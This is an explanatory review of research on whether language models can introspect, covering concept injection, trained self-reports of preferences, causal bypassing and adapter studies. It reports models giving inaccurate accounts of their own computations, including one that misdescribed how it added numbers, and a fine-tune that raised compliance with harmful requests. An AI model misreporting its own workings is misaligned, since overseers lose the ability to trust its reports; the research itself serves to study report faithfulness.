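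A concept's absence from a Jacobian readout is therefore weak evidence that the model could not report it, and its presence does not fully establish that the model could. In the sports test, Claude was about to name the sport anyway, and most of the other evidence comes from altered activations. A more direct test would take readouts while a model processes ordinary text, ask it afterwards what it had been thinking about, and check whether the readouts predict its answers better than an outside observer who sees only the text.

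### Reporting soccer without representing the thought

To name soccer as the sport it has chosen, a model needs to represent soccer, but not the fact that it is thinking about soccer. Singh and colleagues require this second-order content for introspection. The model could put "I was thinking of" in front of the word "soccer", much as Byrne's rule turns a judgement about the world into a report of a belief.

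Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether J-space contents are second-order or first-order contents in a more accessible form. Words about mental activity, such as "thinking" and "focused", appear in some readouts, but not in most.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, similarly distinguish global availability, which makes information usable for many purposes, from self-monitoring, which gives a system information about itself. They think the J-space provides global availability and shows preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They also point out that reports can be wrong even in a system with a workspace, and cite the model that gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. They note that accurate introspection in people is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. Claude might similarly be able to report intermediate results such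 as 21 and 42 but not how it had calculated them.

Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that the study had not shown information entering a workspace in the sudden, all-or-nothing way it does in the brain. The researchers then gave Claude inputs that blended two country names. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache see this as evidence of a workspace with limited capacity, though they say it is still unclear whether its limits resemble those in people. The result doesn't bear on self-monitoring, since the model could settle on a country without representing that it had done so.

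The most suggestive sign of self-monitoring appeared when Claude was told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. When the forbidden concept appeared in its readouts, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, because Claude copied the sentence perfectly and its output showed no sign of failure.

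They acknowledge that the instruction alone might have produced these words. People usually fail to follow such an instruction, so a model could associate it with failure without detecting a failure of its own. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, which left almost no successful attempts for comparison. Researchers could create successful attempts by removing the concept's lens vector while Claude copies the sentence. If "damn" then disappeared from the readouts, that would be much better evidence that Claude was responding to its own lapse.

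## Training models to report on themselves

Training can make a model's self-reports much more accurate. Binder and colleagues showed this for models' predictions of their own next response, and Ferrara's trained copy of Qwen2.5-7B reported every change of a kind that the original model had always denied. But researchers train a model on the correct words, not on how to arrive at them, so its reports can become accurate without coming to depend on the states they describe.

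### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that common sense could not predict. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, and drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. A character picks the option with the higher score,

score = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ,

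where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth has to choose between two condos (the numbers are invented):

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 30 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Natural light | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Quiet | 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Walkability | −40 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

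Condo A scores 27 − 64 + 30 + 2 − 20 = −25 and condo B scores 12 − 24 + 36 + 9 − 4 = 29, so Macbeth picks B, mostly because he dislikes high ceilings. The models' training data contained 50 such choices for each character but none of the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models to consider a choice but output only how heavily they weighted each attribute. These stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. The models could not have worked out their weights by rereading their choices, because those conversations contained none. Common sense does not explain the match either, since the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 when the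 original models answered the same questions.

A second round of training, on the correct weights for half the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best published result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The models also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as which cereal they think Jean Valjean would choose. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

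The cereal result is broader but easier to explain without self-knowledge. Common sense presumably guides both a model's choice for Jean Valjean and its report of that choice, so the training may just have taught the models to express a sensible guess as five numbers. If another model with the same training could guess the weights equally well, the improvement would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

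### One set of choices, two lessons

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that their models introspected. Fifty training examples that teach a model to avoid high ceilings when choosing for Macbeth may also teach it to describe Macbeth as disliking them. The description would then match the choices because both came from the same examples, even if neither depended on the other.

*Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) discusses this general problem. In a causal bypass, a model produces an accurate report through a process that does not depend on the state the report describes. To detect one here, researchers would have to change the preference inside the model and leave the rest alone. If they altered whatever makes the model avoid high ceilings, so that its choices implied a weight of 40 instead of −80, a report grounded in the preference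 would move towards 40, while a separately learned description would stay at −80. Training the model on new choices would not distinguish the two, because the new examples could again teach it both the preference and a separate description of it.

Morris and Plunkett think it matters for safety whether a model's self-report is a fixed description or is grounded in its internal state, in which case the report would change as the state does. A fixed description, such as "I am risk-seeking", may be wrong in unfamiliar situations, and no training can supply a description for every situation.

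The results are also harder to interpret because the models were describing Macbeth. A model could store "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as a fact about a character and use it both to choose and to report. The report would then be grounded in what drives the choice, but it would not be evidence of self-knowledge. Researchers could test this by asking what Macbeth looks for in a condo, without telling the model to imagine being him, and checking whether the answers are just as accurate.

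### Reports that become accurate late

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the difference between grounded and ungrounded reports in the models' components. They repeated the training on choices with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. They left each model's own weights unchanged and trained an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. For an input **x** to one of the model's weight matrices **W**, the output becomes

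**Wx** + **BAx**,

where **A** and **B** are the adapter's much smaller matrices (a constant that scales the second term is left out). Removing the adapter from a layer removes whatever the training taught that layer.

The study measured decision performance and faithfulness. Decision performance is the correlation between a character's true weights and the weights implied by the model's choices. Faithfulness is the correlation between those implied weights and the weights the model reports.

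Models of every size reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest were somewhat faithful, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training made them choose by random preferences instead, and their reports stopped matching their choices. Only the 32-billion-parameter model began to regain faithfulness. With better training settings, its decision performance rose from 0.82 after 1,000 steps to 0.92 after 3,000, and its faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83, even though it was never trained on reports.

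If the model had learned to describe its preference as readily as it learned the preference itself from each choice, faithfulness and decision performance should have risen together. The delay suggests that something else had to change first, although descriptions might simply take more examples to learn. The delay did not appear in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, where faithfulness either rose along with decision performance or stayed low.

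Qwen's early failure occurred mostly when it answered immediately. When the same model could reason in writing first, its faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training. Perhaps it could work out its preferences by considering imaginary choices. If so, the model could use the information early on but only later became able to report it directly.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from the bottom in one version and from the top in another. The preferences disappeared or returned five or six layers (of 64) earlier in the faithful model than in the unfaithful one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model already has machinery for putting preferences into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if it is available early enough. A preference that first enters the computation at layer 49 can still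 affect a choice between "A" and "B", but machinery at layer 38 cannot use it.

The researchers tested this on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which had not learned to report accurately when training could affect every layer. When they trained an adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became much more faithful and its decision performance still reached at least 0.75. To check whether a smaller adapter would have this effect in any position, they also trained only later layers, and faithfulness was about zero or negative. This is better evidence than comparing two checkpoints (saved versions of one model), because the researchers controlled where the model could store its preferences.

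The researchers do not know why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the larger model, or why the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had negative faithfulness, meaning that these models' reports tended to be the opposite of their choices.

### Whether choice and report use the same parts

If a report draws on the same stored preference as a choice, many of the same components should matter for both. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained small adapters, each for one new character, on top of the model's checkpoints at 1,000 and 3,000 steps. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both had learned the same character from the same data and chose well, but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

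They then switched each adapter on gradually and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the change in the model's output. This gave a list of scores **d** for decisions and another list **r** for reports, which they compared by cosine similarity:

similarity = (**d** · **r**) / (‖**d**‖ ‖**r**‖).

Suppose an adapter had only three components, with scores of (3, 2, 0) for reports. If its scores for decisions were (4, 1, 0), the similarity would be 0.94. If they were (0, 1, 4), it would be 0.13, because the component with the highest score for decisions would have a score of zero for reports.

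The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Layer 38 mattered most for reports in both groups. For decisions, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate group and layer 49 in the inaccurate group, as one would expect if the inaccurate group's preferences entered too late to be reported.

These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the matrices that mattered most for one task and measuring the effect on the other. The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

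The similarity score does not depend on whether a report is true or on what it means. The researchers need to know which tokens make up the choice and which make up the report, but the report could be in a code or language that nobody can read. The score could therefore be useful when a model describes something that nobody can check. A true report with a low score might be a causal bypass, which Atkinson and colleagues describe as the work of a "correct confabulator".

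The method is not yet reliable enough to judge a single report. The scores of the two groups overlap, and the researchers warn that a low score is not strong evidence of an unfaithful report. The scores could also reflect some other effect of the extra training, because every accurate adapter was built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this confound in a separate test of 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint. Characters with higher similarity tended to have more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

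### Learning to describe one's own features

Models can also be trained in the same way to describe a model's components. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained several models to describe features from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers inserted a feature's direction into the model's input as if it were a word and asked what kind of text activates the feature. The right answer might be "city names".

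On new features, Llama's descriptions of itself scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, and Qwen3-8B's descriptions of Llama scored 70.3. Llama also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

Singh and colleagues object that this advantage follows from the architecture. Llama's features are directions in the space that Llama computes in, whereas another model has to learn a translation first. The study's own results largely support this objection. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B described its features just as well as it did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained the translation beforehand. The saving in data is still useful, but a nearly identical model would get the same benefit.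 In addition, a researcher inserts the feature, so it is not part of what the model was just computing.

The objection about shared coordinates does not apply to a task that involves only text. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with an added hint, such as "Hint: B", and trained models to predict whether and how Qwen's answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen was completely right in 83.4% of cases and Llama in 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was completely right in 8.9%. Self-simulation could explain Qwen's advantage over Llama, because the question contains everything Qwen needs to work out its answer without the hint.

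### Training on injected concepts

Researchers can use concept injection to generate as many training examples as they like. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models with 500 concepts. In half of the examples, the model learned to report the injected concept. In the rest, it learned to answer no because nothing was injected, the injected vector was random noise, or the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one.

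They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% of the injections. None of the models raised a false alarm in 125 trials without an injection.

Someone discussing Morris and Plunkett's post had proposed asking the model about a concept other than the one injected, since this would mislead a model that was only making up its answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran a similar test on Gemma 2 9B, which identified the injected concept in 89% of trials despite the misleading question. The rate fell to 70% when earlier text had introduced the wrong concept.

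Since the concepts were new, the models had learned more than a list of 500 alarms. But what they learned was still specialised. The researchers built new vectors by other methods, gave them the same average length as the training vectors, and compared their directions:

| How the researchers built the vector | Cosine similarity to the training method | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
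| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training produced a geometric detector, which responds to certain directions, rather than a general anomaly detector. The result for random directions supports this only weakly, because the training explicitly taught the models to answer no to noise. The result for principal components is stronger evidence, though a vector so different from the original may not represent the concept very well.

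In Gemma, the injected vectors for different concepts gradually turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the layers. Their average similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where they were injected, to about 0.75 at layer 41. The researchers could predict the vector that an injection would become by layer 41. Adding this predicted vector directly at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.50, the same as a normal injection, while adding the original vector at that layer gave only 0.33. The untrained model transformed injections in a similarly predictable way. Training therefore seems to have connected an existing process to the model's answer, much as preference training appears to do in models not trained on injections.

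The models' new ability did not make them harder to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed five models towards particular wrong answers, and all five gave those answers more often after the training than before. Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because strong injections often made the original models produce garbled text, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Singh and colleagues would expect other parts of a model to use the output of a real monitor, and these results provide no evidence of that.

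The training also had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without any injection, up from 1%.

### Training very small models

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injected concept. The loss was the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the correct sentence number. Averaged over many layers and injection strengths, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6% on new concepts.

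The gain depended on the training examples. Accuracy reached only 14.9% with random vectors instead of concepts, and 28.2% with concepts always injected at the same layer. Larger models gained less. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 16.8% to 28.3%, although it could already locate every injection at its best layer and strength.

Hahami and colleagues also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task that was not in the training. The small model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to at most 52.2%, which they take as evidence that it had learned a general way of reading changes to its activations. But guessing gives 50%, so the average rose only from below chance to about chance. Better evidence is that the trained model was always right at its best setting, where the original had never exceeded 49.9%. Some of the ability transferred, but the trained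 model must have averaged only about 50% at the remaining settings.

### Breaking the link between a state and its clues

Injection examples also keep a model from doing well by judging the text alone, which ordinary examples can allow. Suppose a model is trained to report whether it recalled a fact easily, and facts about famous names are usually easy to recall. If fame and easy recall agree in 90% of the training examples, the model can get 90% of its reports right by judging fame alone. If researchers instead make recall easy or hard at random by altering the activations, without changing the text, judging fame would be right only half the time, and the model could do well only by using the state itself.

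A model could report an internal signal accurately by relying on information correlated with it. Rubin and colleagues write that Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced this reliance by training models on interventions, in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. The second round of training by Plunkett and colleagues did not protect against this problem. They trained each model to report the same weights that they had trained it to use, so a separately learned description would fit the examples as well as a grounded report.

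Intervening on a model's activations removes a clue to its internal state only if the intervention breaks the link between the clue and the state. The intervention can also introduce a new clue. If the altered activations look different from natural ones, the model may learn to recognise the alteration instead of the state.

### How far the training carries

One objection to all this work is that training installs a narrow detector for whatever the researchers chose to train on. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's results directly support this objection, and so does the trained vector that greatly improved Gemma-3-27B's detection of injections but made the model worse at recognising replies someone else had written for it.

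Other results show wider transfer. According to a forum post, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the effects of edits to a prompt, and the models' predictions also improved on datasets they had not trained on. For example, they better predicted whether a suggested exam answer or a user's opinion about a personal dispute had influenced them. Earlier training of this kind had usually transferred only between similar tasks, such as from one format of hint to another. But a second model did just as well after the same training, so the improvement apparently came from general knowledge of how models behave.

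In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on explanations of the predictions of other, similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models they were trained to explain. This result is harder to attribute to imitation, because a model that merely copied the explanations should have shown the opposite pattern. The effect appeared only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour during training.

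A different design makes it impossible to memorise one description. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues gave copies of a model different behaviours, such as downplaying medical problems, and trained a single adapter to make each copy describe its own. Because every copy uses the same adapter, differences between the copies' reports must come from the copies themselves. The original form of causal bypass is still possible, because the training that gave a copy its behaviour may also have taught it a description of that behaviour, which the adapter then brings out.

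MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* defines introspection as "privileged, causal self-consistency" between a model's explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues achieved consistency across many situations but found no privileged access. Fonseca Rivera and Africa produced reports that depend on an internal change and that a reader could not match from the text alone, but only for a limited family of vectors. Training on injections would answer the objection only if it improved a model's reports about states that nobody had injected, such as a conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether their training does this.
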